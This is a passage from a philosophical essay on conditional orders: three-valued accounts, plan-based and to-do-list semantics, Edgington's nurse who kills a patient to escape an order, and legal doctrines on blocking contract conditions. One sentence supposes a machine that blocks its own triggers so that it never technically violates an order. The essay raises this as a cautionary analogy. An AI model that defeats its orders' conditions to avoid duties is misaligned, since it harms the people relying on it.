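Nakamura and colleagues also mention a meta-analysis in which only a minority of participants in some tasks judged a false condition "irrelevant". So the wording of the middle option matters. "Neither true nor false" could also mean "I can't tell". *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables* reports experiments on a three-valued system in which people can express ignorance. But ignorance is different from avoidance. A tenant who was away all day may not know whether he violated the window order, because he doesn't know whether it rained. If he knows the day was dry, he knows the order was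 avoided.

All these experiments asked about statements or bets, not orders, so the figures above support Vranas's view of orders only by analogy. Psychologists have also studied conditional requests, and Baratgin's list of publications includes a 2020 chapter with Politzer and Jamet, *Children's comprehension of conditional requests*.

Researchers could test this reading directly by describing a tenant on a dry day and asking adults whether he carried out the order, failed to carry it out, or did neither. The test should also include orders like "if you go out, wear your coat", where the person controls the condition, since Dummett thought the comparison with bets was weakest for such orders.

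### Did anyone give an order?

One participant in the French study, who had been offered only "wins" and "loses", refused both and wrote: "here there is no bet". This is different from saying that Mary made a bet that was called off. The same distinction applies to orders. Perhaps the landlord gave an order that is void on dry days, or perhaps he gave no order unless it rains. We can't tell from the experiments which view is right, because on both views nobody wins the bet and nobody violates the order.

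The view that there is no order when the condition fails resembles the theory that someone who says "if A, then B" asserts B if A is true and otherwise asserts nothing. Vranas considers a weather forecaster who says "if the wind drops, I predict rain". If the wind doesn't drop, he finds it more natural to say that she made a conditional prediction that was neither accurate nor inaccurate than to say that she made no prediction.

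He takes the same view of questions. Someone who asks "if you pay rent, how much do you pay?" has asked a conditional question, even if the other person pays no rent. His marriage advice example is similar, though he concedes that when the condition fails it is as if nobody had given any advice.

These arguments rely on what sounds natural to Vranas, and an opponent may disagree. A better argument is that people can respond to the order before anyone knows whether the condition will hold. Suppose a landlord says on Monday, "if it rains tomorrow, close the window". On Monday evening the tenant can ask which window the landlord means, complain that the order is unfair, or oil the hinges so that he can obey it. The landlord can also withdraw it. If there is no order unless it rains on Tuesday, it is hard to say what the tenant is complaining about or what the landlord is withdrawing.

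The opponent could reply that the landlord has only arranged for an order to come into force if it rains, and that the tenant is complaining about this arrangement. But the arrangement has content, a speaker and an addressee, and people can withdraw it or object to it, so there seems to be little reason not to call it a conditional order.

### The same idea applied to obligations

"If it rains, you ought to close the window" is a statement about what you ought to do, not an order, so it can be true or false. In *Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations* (2025, DEON proceedings), Égré, Rossi and Sprenger give such statements a third value. Like de Finetti, they hold that a conditional is void when its condition is false, and they compare it to a bet that is off. The statement about the window is therefore neither true nor false on a dry day.

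When the condition is true, the conditional has the value of its consequent. But what you ought to do can depend on what you know, so on this account you first update the available information by supposing that the condition is true, and then ask what you ought to do given the updated information.

They illustrate this step with the philosopher Derek Parfit's well-known puzzle about ten trapped miners. The miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is about to flood both shafts, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, and blocking the wrong one kills all ten. If they block neither, one miner dies.

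The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, given what they know. Yet it also seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A, and if the miners are in shaft B, they ought to block shaft B. Since the miners must be in one of the two, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one.

Égré and colleagues avoid this conclusion. Rescuers who accept that the miners are in shaft A can conclude that they ought to block it. But rescuers who know only that the miners are in one shaft or the other can't reason separately about each possibility and then combine the results, because supposing that they know where the miners are may change what they ought to do.

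Vranas's rule for orders has no step for updating information. Suppose someone orders the rescuers, "if the miners are in shaft A, block shaft A". The miners are there, but the rescuers don't know it and sensibly block neither shaft. They have violated the order even though they did what they ought to have done. Perhaps it was a bad order to give people who didn't know where the miners were. Or perhaps the speaker meant "if you find out that the miners are in shaft A", which would be Fine's subjective reading of the condition.

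The account of conditional obligation has an awkward consequence. Égré and colleagues define a person as accepting a statement if it is not false in any situation that her information leaves open. Someone who is certain that the day is dry therefore accepts both "if it rains, you ought to close the window" and "if it rains, you ought to leave the window open", because both are void in every situation she considers possible.

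They could reply that such conditionals are of little use to anyone who is certain that it isn't raining. The corresponding orders cause less trouble, because Vranas distinguishes satisfying an order from merely obeying it. On a dry day, a tenant who has received both "if it rains, close the window" and "if it rains, leave the window open" obeys both, in Vranas's sense, but satisfies neither.

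## What the if-clause attaches to

Vranas's pair records when "if it rains, close the window" is satisfied and when it is violated, but not what the words "if it rains" contribute. They might limit the landlord's act of giving an order, so that he orders something only if it rains, or they might be part of what he orders. Some linguists think they limit an unspoken "must" in the sentence, and Fine thinks they help to describe a plan. These proposals differ only in how they describe dry days.

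### A condition on the act of ordering

Dummett compared a conditional order to a sealed envelope. In Parsons's version, the envelope is marked "To be opened in the event that the weather is fine", and the slip inside reads "Attack at dawn". If the weather is bad, the troops leave the envelope shut and no order takes effect.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used a similar image for conditional statements in 1963. In *How to do conditional things with words* (2016), the linguist von Fintel objects that a conditional order commits people at once, just as someone who makes a conditional bet may have to set money aside. Troops who couldn't see inside the envelope until dawn would have no reason to prepare for an attack the night before.

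Parsons offers defenders a version without the secrecy. The speaker performs a single act with two contents, a condition and an action, and the hearer knows both. If the condition is true, the act makes it impermissible not to attack, just as a plain order would. If the condition is false, the act has no effect. On this version, a plain order is a conditional order whose condition can't be false.

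This still makes it sound as if nothing happened on a day of bad weather. Von Fintel prefers to say that the order takes effect at once. He borrows the linguist Paul Portner's idea that everyone in a conversation has a to-do list, which orders add to. A conditional order adds a condition paired with an action, and the person should carry out every action whose condition is true. One of his examples pairs "have one extra beer tonight" with the condition that the talk goes badly. If the talk goes well, the pair is still on the list but requires no action.

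Parsons's main objection concerns more complicated sentences. "Attack unless the weather is fine" can easily be rewritten as "attack if the weather is not fine", and "attack only if the weather is fine" as "don't attack if the weather is not fine". But "attack if and only if the weather is fine" covers what to do in both kinds of weather, so no single pair of a condition and an action matches it, and it would need its own kind of speech act. An order to attack unless the weather is fine, and otherwise to flee, though only on a Thursday, would need yet another kind, with four contents. People can make such sentences as long as they like, so the account would need infinitely many kinds of speech act.

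A defender could reply that "if and only if" gives two conditional orders at once. The troops are to attack if the weather is fine and not to attack if it isn't, and a to-do list can hold both pairs. The Thursday order can be split similarly. This reply handles Parsons's examples, but not an order that offers a choice between two sets of conditional instructions. Putting both sets on the list would turn the choice into a demand for both.

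### A condition in what is ordered

Parsons proposes instead that there is only one kind of commanding and that the condition is part of the command's content. He represents this content as a function that takes the actual circumstances and returns a requirement, which is the set of situations that would comply. For example, the requirement that the troops attack contains two of his four situations, attacking in fine weather and attacking in bad weather.

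| Actual situation | "Attack if the weather is fine" requires | "Attack if and only if the weather is fine" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, troops attack | An attack (met) | An attack (met) |
| Fine, no attack | An attack (not met) | An attack (not met) |
| Bad, troops attack | Nothing (can't fail) | No attack (not met) |
| Bad, no attack | Nothing (can't fail) | No attack (met) |

In bad weather, the function for the "if" order returns all four situations. Since every situation meets the requirement, Parsons says that the order has no effect. The "if and only if" order requires something whatever the weather, so it has no disputed cases.

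Parsons also writes these functions as sets of pairs of situations (w, w′). Here w is the actual situation and w′ is a situation that would comply. The conditional order and its contrapositive then come out as follows:

- "If A, do B" = all pairs (w, w′) where A is false in w or B is true in w′.
- "If not B, let it not be that A" = all pairs (w, w′) where B is true in w or A is false in w′.

The "or" in each line expresses the material conditional. But the imperative mood applies only to the second part of each sentence, so we check the condition in the actual situation and the action in the situation that would comply. The two orders are therefore different sets, which preserves the asymmetry the material reading couldn't explain.

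If w and w′ are both the actual situation, each line reduces to "A is false or B is true", which is exactly the material reading's condition for satisfaction. Parsons's function shows that the order has no effect in bad weather, but it doesn't settle whether the troops then satisfy it. Someone who accepts the function can say that they do, because they meet a requirement that can't fail, or that they don't, because nobody satisfies an order that requires nothing.

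Parsons extends the idea by treating commands and assertions as special cases of one speech act, which he calls "imperassertion". On his account, the order to attack if the weather is fine lets its hearer either believe that the weather isn't fine or intend to attack. This works well for troops who see that it is raining and don't attack. But a soldier who wrongly believes that it is raining has also taken one of the two options, even though the function returns a requirement to attack, which he fails to meet.

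### A condition on the force of the order

In *Restricting and Embedding Imperatives*, Charlow starts from Portner's to-do lists and asks what "if the temperature drops, shut the window" adds to one. Portner had suggested that "shut the window" goes on the list once the temperature drops. Charlow objects that this is too late, because as soon as someone gives the order, it is normally true that you must shut the window if the temperature drops, even if it never does.

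Another possibility is to add the material conditional to the list immediately. Charlow (2013), in *Logic and Semantics for Imperatives*, argues against this with three pieces of advice for someone packing a bag:

- If it rains, take the umbrella and leave the sunglasses.
- If it doesn't rain, take the sunglasses and leave the umbrella.
- Take both, since we don't know whether it will rain.

This advice is sensible, but on the material reading nobody could follow all of it, because someone who takes both items violates the first order if it rains and the second if it doesn't. Counting orders as avoided when their conditions fail doesn't help, since one of the two conditions must hold.

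Charlow's solution is to give each person a separate to-do list for each state of information she might be in. "If the temperature drops, shut the window" adds shutting the window to the list for every state that includes both what she knows now and the fact that the temperature drops. An unconditional order adds its action to the list for every state that includes what she knows now. Someone who is packing without knowing the weather uses the list for her present information, which includes taking both items.

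The solution produces conflicting orders for the state in which she has learned that it will rain. "Take both" is a plain order, so it is on the list for that state too, and the list then contains orders both to take the sunglasses and to leave them. Charlow could avoid this by treating "take both" as conditional on not knowing the weather, as "since we don't know" suggests.

One might reply to the packing example that "if it rains" is short for "if it rains and you know it". Charlow rejects this, arguing that the natural reading of the advice includes nothing about what anyone knows. Either way, the person acts on the information she has, so the practical result is much the same.

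Stefan Kaufmann and Magdalena Schwager (later Magdalena Kaufmann) developed a different account, on which "open the window" contains an unspoken word similar to "should". The if-clause then works much as it does in "if it's hot, you should open the window". *Iffy Endorsements* (Kaufmann and Kaufmann 2021) explains that the if-clause limits a second unspoken word, like the "must" in "she must be home by now", and so limits "should" only indirectly. Roughly, "if it's hot, open the window" means that in every normal situation that fits what we know and in which it is hot, opening the window is the thing to do. It doesn't cover situations in which it isn't hot.

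Kaufmann and Kaufmann use this to explain why some replies sound odd. Suppose a friend is wondering whether to host a dinner. You can reply, "If you want to host the dinner, you have to buy a bigger table, so don't even think about it." But it is strange to say, "If you want to host the dinner, buy a bigger table, so don't even think about it." It is just as strange to end with "so yes, do host it", which suggests that the problem isn't a conflict between the speaker's wishes. They argue that the conditional order covers only situations in which the friend wants to host, so it can't help her decide whether to do so.

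This counts against the material reading. If the order meant "either give up the dinner or buy a bigger table", it would bear directly on whether to host the dinner, and we would struggle to explain why either conclusion sounds wrong.

Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, also thinks that an if-clause limits the circumstances in which an order applies, but she denies that giving such an order is a conditional speech act. On her account, even plain orders have unstated conditions. A teacher who tells you to finish your homework doesn't expect you to do it if you would have to harm yourself or someone else. An if-clause only makes some of these conditions explicit.

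For Roberts, someone who accepts an order adds a conditional goal to her other goals. She drops it when she has achieved it or when it can no longer apply. Suppose a tenant agrees to close the window if it rains this afternoon, and the afternoon stays dry. By evening she has dropped the goal without achieving it. This is close to what Vranas calls an avoided order, but Roberts reaches it by asking what accepting an order commits someone to, rather than by adding a third status to "satisfied" and "violated".

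### A condition as part of a plan

On Fine's account, an order is complied with by a plan, which he defines as a function from situations to actions. A plan that complies with "if it rains, take an umbrella" assigns the action of taking an umbrella to the situation in which it rains. It assigns what Fine calls the null action (doing nothing) to situations in which the order requires nothing.

This may look like Parsons's function with actions in place of requirements. But Parsons gives each order one function, whereas for Fine several plans can comply with the same order. Fine shows why this matters with two orders that offer a choice between sets of instructions:

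| Order | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| One | Umbrella if it rains, parasol if it's sunny | Coat if it rains, hat if it's sunny |
| Two | Umbrella if it rains, hat if it's sunny | Coat if it rains, parasol if it's sunny |

Both orders allow an umbrella or a coat when it rains and a parasol or a hat when it's sunny, so Parsons's function returns the same requirements for both. Yet someone packing the night before could prepare for the first order with an umbrella and a parasol, but that combination would be wrong for the second. Plans capture this difference because each plan covers both kinds of weather.

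Fine wants his logic to guide action, and he imagines the addressee as a robot. People give the robot information in statements and instructions in imperatives, and it has to work out what to do from these alone. A person can often guess what the speaker of a tangled order wants, but the robot needs a definite method. Fine therefore requires that any order can be rewritten in a "normal form", as a choice among plans that specify what to do in particular situations. He thinks this matters more for instructions than for information, because people need to see how to follow an instruction, whereas they believe information and then ask what follows from it.

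Two rules make the rewriting possible. Import-export turns "if A, then if B, do C" into "if A and B, do C". Simplification turns "if A or B, do C" into "if A, do C, and if B, do C". Together they turn "if it rains or snows, then if you're at home, close the window" into "if it rains and you're at home, close the window, and if it snows and you're at home, close the window".

1. Simplification splits it into "if it rains, then if you're at home, close the window" and "if it snows, then if you're at home, close the window".
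2. Import-export turns these into "if it rains and you're at home, close the window" and "if it snows and you're at home, close the window".

The robot can now check its situation against each condition. Logicians dispute both rules for conditionals in general, and people who accept them usually do so because the rules sound right. Fine argues that without them it is hard to see how to put every order into normal form. But he says he is trying to represent reasoning with imperatives clearly, not to describe how people use them, so a rule that is useful for instructing a robot could still be wrong about English.

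Simplification also causes a problem if we may swap logically equivalent conditions. "It rains" is equivalent to "it rains, or it rains and there is a strong wind", so "if it rains, take an umbrella" becomes "if it rains, or it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella". Simplification then gives us "if it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella". Someone could reasonably give the first order and not the last, since an umbrella is little use in a strong wind.

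Fine keeps Simplification and drops the rule that equivalent conditions can always be swapped. Parsons can't drop that rule, because he treats a condition as the set of situations in which it is true, and equivalent conditions are true in the same situations. On Parsons's account, someone who leaves her umbrella at home in a rainy gale has violated the order, but on Fine's she may not have if the speaker meant the order to allow exceptions.

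In the dry cases, Fine's plans leave the same choice as Parsons's function. If a plan assigns the null action to a dry day, the tenant seems to comply by doing nothing. Fine also considers partial plans, which may assign no action to a dry day, as if the order didn't cover it. He works with complete plans because they are simpler, but he grants that the difference might matter on a very fine-grained view of meaning. This difference is close to the one between satisfying an order trivially and avoiding it.

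### Where the accounts give different verdicts

When it is raining, all these accounts let the tenant conclude from the order "if it rains, close the window" that she should close the window, at least if she knows about the rain. An account that didn't allow this inference would be hard to take seriously, since the order is meant to be used this way.

The accounts differ when the person in Charlow's example doesn't know whether it will rain. Suppose she packs both items and it rains. On Parsons's account, she has violated the order to leave the sunglasses if it rains, while on Charlow's she did what the advice required, given her information. Charlow's verdict is better for judging whether she followed the advice sensibly, although Parsons's more accurately describes what she packed.

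Plans can affect how we evaluate compliance with an order even when its condition is false. Fine tentatively suggests that an order might tell us what to plan as well as what to do. To comply with "take an umbrella if it rains", you would then have to adopt the plan in a way that meant you would act on it if it rained. A tenant could adopt a similar plan for the window order on a dry day, and so comply with it nontrivially.

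But on Fine's suggestion, the soldier who took a sleeping pill because rain was forecast with certainty would not have complied, since he had no working plan to attack in fine weather. The main reason for rejecting accounts like Stalnaker's was that they imply he disobeyed, so the same verdict is a reason for caution about Fine's. Fine's suggestion works better as an account of how to take an order seriously than as a test of whether someone violated it.

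The accounts also differ over which orders conflict. Charlow discusses the orders "if you turn the A/C on, shut the window" and "if you turn the A/C on, do not shut the window". Vranas counts them as consistent, because it is possible to violate neither. Charlow finds them plainly inconsistent and says no argument could persuade him otherwise.

Parsons's function shows why both verdicts are tempting. If the air conditioning is on, the function assigns the two orders together a requirement that nobody can meet. Charlow is right about that, and a speaker who gave both orders would deserve a complaint. If the air conditioning is off, the requirement is one that nobody can fail to meet, so Vranas is right that the recipient can avoid the conflict by leaving the air conditioning off.

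## Making the condition false on purpose

Leaving the air conditioning off is a harmless way to avoid a conditional order, but other ways are terrible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dorothy Edgington imagines a doctor on an emergency ward who tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing." The nurse smothers the patient with a pillow. In the morning the condition is false, so the order requires nothing of the nurse.

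Edgington uses the case against the material reading. On that reading, the doctor told the nurse to make it true that either the patient is not alive in the morning or the nurse changes the dressing. The nurse made that true by killing the patient, so he can say he was carrying out the doctor's order, which nobody would accept.

Unlike the person in Kenny's marriage example, the nurse made the conditional true by his own action. If doing that is ever a way of carrying out a conditional order, he carried this one out.

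Edgington also considers a version of the material reading based on the philosopher Frank Jackson's work. Jackson keeps the truth table for "if" but adds that someone who asserts a conditional signals that she would stand by it if she learned that its condition was true. On this version, the doctor ordered the nurse to make the conditional true and indicated that she would still order this if she knew the patient would survive. Edgington replies that the nurse still did what the doctor ordered and has no reason to care what she would have ordered in other circumstances.

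### Unreasonable ways of obeying

Defenders of the material reading can blame the nurse's method. People who give orders rely on hearers to know, without being told, which ways of obeying are reasonable. Such unspoken understandings are part of what is called pragmatics. If the nurse changed the dressing so badly that he almost strangled the patient, he would have obeyed the order, though not as the doctor intended. Perhaps the nurse who kills the patient also obeys the order, in a much worse unintended way.

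Edgington agrees about the clumsy nurse but thinks it stretches pragmatics too far to describe the killer the same way. She adds a less dramatic case, in which Fred asks his head of department to arrange for him to give the Kant lectures if his appointment is extended. The head agrees, but does everything she can to prevent the extension. It is hard to believe that she is doing what Fred asked, even in a way he didn't intend.

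The difference between the two nurses supports Edgington. The clumsy nurse did what was ordered, but did it badly, so an understanding about how to change a dressing properly can count against that nurse's technique. The killer has no technique to criticise, because he never changed a dressing.

The objection to the material reading doesn't depend on how horrifying murder is. Suppose the patient instead dies of her injuries while the nurse is reading in the next room. It would still be very odd to say that he carried out the order about the dressing. The murder does make the material reading's verdict harder to dismiss. A defender can call "satisfied" a harmless technicality when the patient dies of her injuries, but less easily when the nurse has killed her and offers it as an excuse.

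### Avoided, but not innocent

Vranas would count the order as avoided. That better describes what the nurse achieved, because by morning there was no living patient whose dressing he could change or neglect.

But this means that he didn't violate the order, which can seem almost as bad as saying that he satisfied it. A colleague who forgets to change a living patient's dressing does violate his order. Vranas's notions of satisfaction and violation depend only on what happened to the patient and her dressing, so the order has the same status whether she died of her injuries or was smothered with a pillow.

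This is a serious problem only if every wrong connected with an order must violate that order. Nobody thinks the killer behaved better than his forgetful colleague. Someone who accepts the third-value reading has to explain what the killer did wrong without saying he violated the order about the dressing.

The obvious explanation is that the nurse had other duties. Silva says that he violated a tacit assumption that he should preserve the patient's life and disregarded his responsibilities as a healthcare professional. A nurse who smothers a patient without having any instructions about dressings does the same wrong, so Silva is right that we don't need the order to explain the wrong.

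Fred's head of department, by contrast, has no general duty to get his appointment extended. If she had never agreed to anything, she could have opposed the extension because she thought his work was poor. She probably still can after agreeing, though she ought to warn him. But she shouldn't oppose it to save herself the trouble of arranging his lectures. This wrong depends on her agreement with Fred, so her other duties can't fully explain it.

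Another explanation appeals to the purpose of the order. The doctor presumably wanted the patient to recover, and a clean dressing would help. Killing the patient defeats that purpose much more thoroughly than neglecting the dressing. Fred wanted to give the lectures, and his head of department made sure he wouldn't.

However, people often defeat the purpose of a request without doing anything wrong. Suppose a neighbour says "if you have any apples left over, bring me some", and you bake all your apples into pies. You made the condition false, but she has no complaint, because you never owed it to her to have apples left over. The purpose of the doctor's order explains why the doctor cares whether the patient lives, but it doesn't explain why the nurse must act on that concern. He must do so because he has a duty not to kill.

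The third possibility is that some conditional orders come with an unstated ban on preventing the condition. When Fred asks his head of department to arrange the lectures if his appointment is extended, he relies on her not to block the extension to get out of arranging them. If she accepted that as part of the agreement, she broke the agreement, even though she merely avoided his explicit request. This explains why it matters that she agreed.

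The ban can't accompany every conditional order. Dummett's child may stay at home instead of going out in her coat, and someone told "if you spill something, wipe it up" should try not to spill anything. The ban also needs a limit where it does apply. If the head of department must do nothing that makes the extension less likely, she can't give an honest opinion of Fred's work. A more reasonable ban would forbid her only from blocking the extension in order to escape his request.

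Whether an order is satisfied normally doesn't depend on motive, but a ban like this makes her motive relevant. The two are consistent because some orders are about motives. For example, someone can violate "don't vote against him out of spite" only by acting from spite.

The unstated ban best explains Fred's case, while the nurse's other duties are enough to show that he acted wrongly. We still need a way to tell which orders include the ban.

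### What the speaker wants of the condition

Speakers differ in whether they want the condition to come about. The doctor wants the patient to live. A parent who says "if you go out, wear your coat" may not mind whether the child goes out. A host who says "if you spill something, wipe it up" would prefer no spill. All three sentences have the same form, so the hearer has to use the situation to tell what the speaker wants.

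The table gives each outcome a made-up value for the speaker. Only comparisons within a row matter.

| Order | Condition true, order satisfied | Condition true, order violated | Condition false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If the patient is alive, change the dressing" | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| "If you go out, wear your coat" | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| "If you spill something, wipe it up" | 10 | 8 | 12 |

If the condition holds, all three speakers would rather the hearer satisfied the order than violated it. This preference fits Edgington's account of conditional desire, on which to desire that B if A is to prefer "A and B" to "A and not B". A is true in both outcomes, so a person can have this preference whether or not they want A to be true. Only the last column shows the speakers' attitudes to the condition.

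In the doctor's case, a living patient with a new dressing is worth 10, a living patient with an old dressing is worth 8, and a dead patient is worth 0. Violating the order loses two points, and killing the patient to prevent its condition loses ten, so the doctor would much rather have the order violated. A nurse who cared only about not violating orders would be indifferent between changing the dressing and killing the patient. A machine that can block its own triggers would have the same problem if its designers counted only violations.

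A guest who knocks over a glass so that he can wipe up the wine fully satisfies the host's order but leaves the host worse off, with 10 instead of 12. Whether an order was satisfied or violated is therefore a poor guide to how well things went for the person who gave it, unless we also know if she wanted the condition to be true.

Adding numbers to Edgington's competition example shows how far a conditional preference can differ from an ordinary one. The entrant wants you to pass on the news straight away if she wins. Suppose winning is worth 100 to her if you do so and 99 if you delay, and losing is worth 0. She has a 1 in 100 chance of winning, and if she wins, you are as likely to delay as not.

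Now consider the material conditional "either she doesn't win, or you pass on the news straight away". It is true if she loses, which has a probability of 0.99, or if she wins and you are prompt, which has a probability of 0.005. It is false only if she wins and you delay. We can work out how much she should expect to get in each case:

- If the conditional is true: (0.99 × 0 + 0.005 × 100) / 0.995 ≈ 0.5
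- If the conditional is false: 99

She would much rather the conditional were false, because that would mean she had won. Yet she still prefers that you pass on the news promptly if she wins. If she were certain to win, the conditional's being true would have a value of 100 for her and its being false a value of 99, so she would want it to be true, in line with her conditional preference. With a 99% chance of winning, the values would be about 98 and 99, so she would want it to be false even though her conditional preference was the same.

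Edgington claims more generally that there is no statement X for which preferring X to not-X always amounts to having the conditional preference. In particular, the entrant doesn't get what she wanted if she loses and then learns that you would have told her the news had she won.

The doctor's order is similar. If the patient is alive, she wants the nurse to replace the old dressing rather than leave it on. She also wants the patient to live, but that is a separate wish that her order doesn't express.

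Assigning a single value to every outcome in which the condition is false is often too simple, because the person who gave the order may welcome some ways of making it false and object to others. Parents who tell their daughter to report any failed test would be delighted if she avoided failing by studying, but dismayed if she avoided it by staying home on test days. A shop manager who says "if a customer complains, offer a refund" would like to have no complaints, but wouldn't want an assistant to achieve this by hiding the complaint forms.

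In such cases, it is more useful to ask whether the speaker would object to a particular way of preventing the condition. But an objection doesn't establish a ban. A parent may secretly hope that the child will go outside, but the child does nothing wrong by staying in if nobody has told her so. An unstated ban is most plausible when the speaker would object, the hearer can be expected to know this, and the speaker is relying on the hearer not to interfere. Fred's case meets all three criteria, but the request for leftover apples doesn't meet the last one.

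### Intending to act if the condition holds

Someone who accepts a conditional order usually forms a conditional intention. For example, the tenant who agrees to close the window if it rains intends to close it if it rains. One might think that preventing the condition is inconsistent with such an intention, and that the head of department went wrong in this way.

People often sensibly intend to do something if a condition comes true while also trying to prevent that condition. Someone who intends to see a doctor if her back gets worse can rest so that it doesn't. She still has the intention, and would act on it if her back got worse anyway. It would be strange if her intention required her not to rest.

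The head of department may be equally sincere in intending to arrange the lectures if she fails to stop the extension. If so, she didn't mislead Fred about what she would do if his appointment were extended. She also isn't at fault under Fine's suggestion that complying with an order might involve adopting a plan, because she has a plan for that situation and would act on it. Her fault is that she intends to stop the extension.

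The nurse could also have a conditional intention of this kind. Suppose he tries to kill the patient with the pillow, but she survives, and in the morning he changes her dressing as instructed. He has then satisfied the doctor's order. That is the right verdict on the order about the dressing, even if it sounds strange, but we can infer little about his conduct from it.

Sometimes the speaker even hopes that the hearer will avoid having to carry out the order by making its condition false. A manager might say "if you're late for the meeting, bring cakes for everyone" in the hope that employees will arrive on time to avoid buying cakes. Conditional statements can have a similar effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who hears "If you press that switch, there will be an explosion" and trusts the speaker gains a reason not to press it.

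Wanting to escape the order is therefore not always a bad motive. It is a bad motive for the head of department because Fred was relying on her not to act on it, whereas the manager was relying on her employees to act on it.

### How the law treats someone who blocks a condition

Courts have had to settle similar questions about contracts. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach*, defines a condition as an uncertain event that normally has to occur before a party must perform a duty.

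The Restatement's scheme resembles the third-value reading. A party who fully performs a duty discharges it, meaning that the duty ends. A party who fails to perform when performance is due commits a breach. If the condition can no longer occur, the duty also ends, but without performance or breach.

For example, an inventor receives $10,000 to perfect an invention and promises to repay it only out of royalties received during his lifetime. Despite diligent efforts, he never obtains a patent or earns any royalties, and he dies six years later. His estate owes nothing, because he neither repaid the money nor broke his promise.

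Under section 245 of the Restatement, when a party's breach "contributes materially" to the failure of a condition on his own duty, the law excuses the failure, and his duty can fall due anyway. American lawyers call this the prevention doctrine. In one illustration, a building owner agrees to pay $20,000 for repairs once his architect certifies the work. The contractor does the work properly, but the owner persuades the architect to withhold the certificate. The contractor can still claim the money.

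Another example is closer to the nurse's case. Before A and B marry, A agrees to pay B $100,000 if B outlives A. Four years later, A shoots them both. B dies instantly, and A dies the next day. B's estate can claim the $100,000 even though B did not outlive A, and it doesn't have to prove that B would otherwise have lived longer.

Under the Restatement, the doctrine applies only if the party who blocks the condition breached a duty, either one stated in the contract or one that a court supplies, such as the duty of good faith and fair dealing. There is no breach if the other party accepted the risk of such behaviour or if the behaviour was justified.

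The breach must also have made a material difference. In an example about a mining lease, the sale needs government approval, and the seller fails to give the buyer the help needed to obtain it. If the government refuses, the seller is liable unless he can show that it would have refused anyway. He bears the burden of proof because he broke his duty.

A third limit is the parties' intent. The New York judgment *Thor Props., LLC v Chetrit Group LLC* treats the doctrine as a form of the duty of good faith and holds that it applies only when consistent with that intent. If a contract clearly lets someone withdraw, a court shouldn't use the doctrine to remove that freedom.

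A party can also block a condition by doing nothing. The Restatement gives the example of a house sale that depends on a bank approving the buyer's mortgage. The buyer has to make reasonable efforts to get approval, though she doesn't have to guarantee it. *Delaware Court Orders Up Prevention Doctrine to Require Reluctant Buyer to Close* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) describes a court applying similar reasoning to a company takeover. The seller could ordinarily force the buyer to complete the deal only if the buyer's loans were available. But the buyer had failed to use its reasonable best efforts to obtain the loans, so it couldn't use their absence to avoid closing.

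Timing matters in other disputes. Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Refuses to Enforce Earn-Out Condition Allegedly Frustrated by Buyer* (2026) discusses a buyer who owed the sellers of a business a further payment if certain conditions were met by a deadline. The sellers alleged that the buyer had delayed a customer's payment until the deadline passed. In February 2026 the court allowed their claim to proceed, without yet deciding whether the allegation was true.

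German law goes further than excusing the failed condition and treats it as satisfied. Section 162 of the Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Title 4. Conditions and specification of time*, applies this rule when a party who would be worse off if the condition came about prevents it in bad faith. The section also works in reverse, as Bitter (2026) explains in *Vorlesung BGB AT*. If a party brings a condition about in bad faith, the law treats it as having failed. This would cover a guest who had a contract to wipe up spills for pay and knocked over a glass to earn the money.

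The German rule covers prevention only when it is done in bad faith. Austria has a similar rule, and its Supreme Court (OGH) has described the limits in more detail. The OGH (1965) held that preventing a condition through negligence alone is not enough for the law to treat the condition as having come about. The OGH (1984) later held that a party may not influence a condition in a way the other party could not fairly expect, given the meaning and purpose of the contract.

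Some conditions depend entirely on one party's choice. Bitter gives the example of a buyer who becomes the owner of goods only when she pays for them. "If you go out, wear your coat" is similar when the parent lets the child decide whether to go out. It would be strange to accuse the child of bad faith for staying in.

English law handles blocked conditions differently. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over the sale of three oil tankers. The buyers had to pay a 10% deposit after a deposit account had been opened, but they failed to provide documents needed to open it. The sellers wanted the court to treat the condition as fulfilled so that they could claim the deposit as a debt.

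The court refused, holding that the sellers could claim damages for the buyers' failure to provide the documents but that the deposit itself had never become due. One of its reasons was that legal fictions, such as pretending that a condition has been fulfilled, make it harder to see the real reasoning. Damages can differ in amount from the deposit because they depend on what the sellers actually lost, and the buyers argued that the sale would have fallen through anyway.

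The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, include another version, which appears in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*. The table compares it with the other rules.

| Rule | What the party who blocks the condition must have done | What happens to the original duty |
|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, section 162 | Prevented the condition in bad faith | The law treats the condition as satisfied |
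| US Restatement, section 245 | Breached a duty and so contributed materially to the condition's failure | It can fall due without the condition |
| UNIDROIT Principles, article 5.3.3 | Prevented the condition contrary to good faith or the duty to cooperate | The party can't rely on the condition's failure |
| English law, after the 2025 ruling | Broke the contract | It never falls due, but the other party can claim damages |

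Each of these rules forbids an act that makes a condition false only if the act involves some further fault, such as bad faith or the breach of another duty. This supports the idea that some conditional orders, but not all, come with a limited ban on such acts. The support is indirect, though, because the parties to a contract bargain for something each of them wants, while a doctor doesn't bargain with a nurse over each instruction.

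The rules differ over whether blocking the condition changes the status of the original duty. Under the English approach, which closely matches the third-value reading, the duty to pay the deposit was avoided, and the buyers' wrong was the breach of a separate duty. The American approach does change that status. Applied to the nurse, it would excuse the condition that the patient survive, so the nurse would have had to change the dressing anyway and would have violated the doctor's order.

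That makes sense for money, which a person can still pay after blocking a condition, but much less sense for the dressing, since a new dressing is of no use to a dead patient. For orders like the doctor's, it is better to say that the nurse avoided the order and committed a far more serious wrong. Fred's request is more like a debt. His head of department could still invite him to give the Kant lectures after his appointment ends, which would be a fair way to make up for what she did.

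## Standing orders that apply on many occasions

The doctor's order about the dressing concerned a single morning and lapsed once the patient was dead. A house rule such as "whenever it rains, close the window" will apply dozens of times a year, and a tenant may follow it on some rainy days and forget on others.

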